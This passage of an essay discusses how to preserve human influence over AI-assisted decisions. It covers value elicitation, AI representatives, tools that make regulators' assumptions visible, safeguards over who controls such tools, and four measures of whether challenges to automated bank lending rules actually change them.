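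Moral Graph Elicitation is one way to collect such reasons. A language model interviews people about difficult cases. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. After reflection, they focused on whether she could talk to a trusted mentor and connect the choice to her own faith. Participants then judged which values would make someone wiser in that situation, and software combined their judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

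That figure measures perceived fairness, not influence. The interviews could also change the values they are supposed to record. Edelman and colleagues believe the interviews reveal the values beneath slogans, but a participant who meant the biblical instruction literally could say the model had replaced her view with a milder one. Participants should therefore be able to reject the model's account of their values.

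Edelman and colleagues imagine AI representatives that use such records to negotiate in real time. If a company's AI planned infrastructure that would affect millions of people, those people's AI representatives could demand limits before construction began and publish their reasons for others to audit. Another proposal is an intermediary that bargains for thousands of consumers and pays a supplier according to how much the supplier benefits them. Pooling their money could restore some economic leverage, but it would help refused borrowers less, because a bank gains little from customers it does not want.

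The representatives are still mostly an idea. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that systems extrapolating from people's past preferences lack accountability. They also leave open how a representative can stay democratic if it acts too fast for people to supervise it.

### AI that shows officials the trade-offs

Caputo gives AI a more modest role. A government is "scrutable" if outsiders can understand its reasons and tell who is responsible for them. Legislators rarely have time to read the technical analysis behind a regulation, so an AI tool could point out the analysis's value assumptions. For example, the tool might show that the benefits exceed the costs only if the agency puts a certain price on a human life or gives little weight to future harm, and then recalculate the result with other figures. A financial regulator could use a similar tool to see how a bank's threshold depends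 on how much harm the bank assumes a wrongful refusal does.

Caputo would let AI do more in routine decisions with clear criteria, but not settle disputes over values. An agency that let AI settle one would risk "values laundering", or hiding a moral choice behind an apparently neutral calculation. Caputo's proposal is also untested, and it cannot help if legislators do not want to supervise an agency. But it should probably come before AI representatives because it is easier to check. Experts can repeat the calculation, and people still make the argument.

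### Who controls the representative

If applicants get their AI representative from the bank, the bank can configure it to point out errors but not challenge the threshold. Caputo warns that a public agency could similarly use its own explanatory chatbot to emphasise a proposal's benefits and play down the alternatives. A technology company could gain power over an agency that depends on its software, and wealthy groups could pay for better tools than everyone else.

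Caputo suggests several safeguards. The law could require agencies to present the strongest case for credible alternatives, and an independent body could check samples of the chatbot's answers. Contracts with suppliers should include the right to audit the system and to switch to another.

A representative for borrowers needs stronger protection, because it is supposed to oppose the bank. A cooperative or a charity could run it with money the bank does not control. Members should be able to read what it argued in their name, correct its account of their values, and replace it. They should also know whether its supplier sells lending software to banks.

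The software representative's powers could be limited without making it too slow. For example, it could object to a new rule within minutes and trigger a two-week pause, but only a vote by members could accept a compromise, so people would decide which values to give up. The bank would need protection from repeated pauses, perhaps a limit of one per rule change.

### Measuring influence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes a scale for human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). It acknowledges that a single number does not show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. Four measures would be more useful for a particular decision system.

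The first is the share of value challenges that lead to a rule change. The bank should count each distinct objection once, or 5,000 AI-written copies of one letter would make the share look tiny. It should also count objections that it rejected or never answered.

The second is the time from a challenge to a change. Suppose the bank receives ten challenges. Two change a rule after six months, and eight are still unanswered after three years. If the bank reports only the average for completed cases, the figure will be six months. It should instead report that 20 percent led to a change within a year and that the rest are still unanswered.

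The third is who started the challenge. If every successful challenge came from the bank's managers or a lenders' association, applicants would have had no direct influence. The bank should also record whether a person chose the objection or an AI representative raised it unprompted.

The last is how many later decisions differ because of the change. The bank can find out by applying the old and new rules to the same applicants.

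Two hypothetical lenders show why these measures matter. Alder Bank receives 2,000 appeals and reverses 600 decisions but changes no rules. Birch Bank receives 200 appeals and reverses 40 decisions, but it also lowers its threshold after one objection, which changes the result for 300 of every 1,000 later applicants.

| | Alder Bank | Birch Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,000 | 200 |
| Decisions reversed | 600 | 40 |
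| Success rate | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Rules changed | 0 | 1 |
| Different results among the next 10,000 applicants | 0 | 3,000 |

Birch's challengers have more influence than Alder's once about 1,870 people have applied. Alder reversed 560 more decisions than Birch, but Birch's challengers change another 300 decisions for every 1,000 applicants. Alder looks more responsive by the usual figures, and its reversals matter a great deal to 600 people. If Alder reverses another 600 decisions next year for the same reasons, it is probably using appeals to avoid fixing a rule.

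Changing a decision does not always improve it, since a lower approval threshold brings more defaults as well as more repaid loans. A lender that raised its threshold after investors lobbied it could also report 300 changed decisions, so lenders should publish who gained and who lost from the changes.

A change after a challenge doesn't prove that the challenge caused it. Birch might have lowered its threshold anyway because it could borrow more cheaply. To estimate the effect of reviews, a bank with objections to 40 rules could review 20 of them this year, chosen at random, and the rest next year. If it changed five of the reviewed rules and one of the others that year, the reviews probably caused about four of the changes, though such small numbers leave a lot of uncertainty.

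A later update can also undo a change. Suppose Birch retrains its model, and applicants who used to score 0.8 now score 0.7. If the bank's threshold is still 0.75, it will refuse them again. Caputo proposes that government agencies give notice and explain the expected effects when an update substantially changes results, reasoning or who is affected. Banks could do the same, so that challengers could ask whether the new scores are more accurate or merely more cautious.

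If organisations published these measures every year, people could also use them to test the gradual disempowerment argument. If the argument is right, then as a bank automates more of its work, comparable challenges will change fewer rules, take longer, or succeed mainly when insiders begin them. The argument would be weaker for that bank if the figures held steady through several rounds of automation. Worsening figures would give applicants and regulators evidence of the loss of human influence while they might still be able to reverse it.
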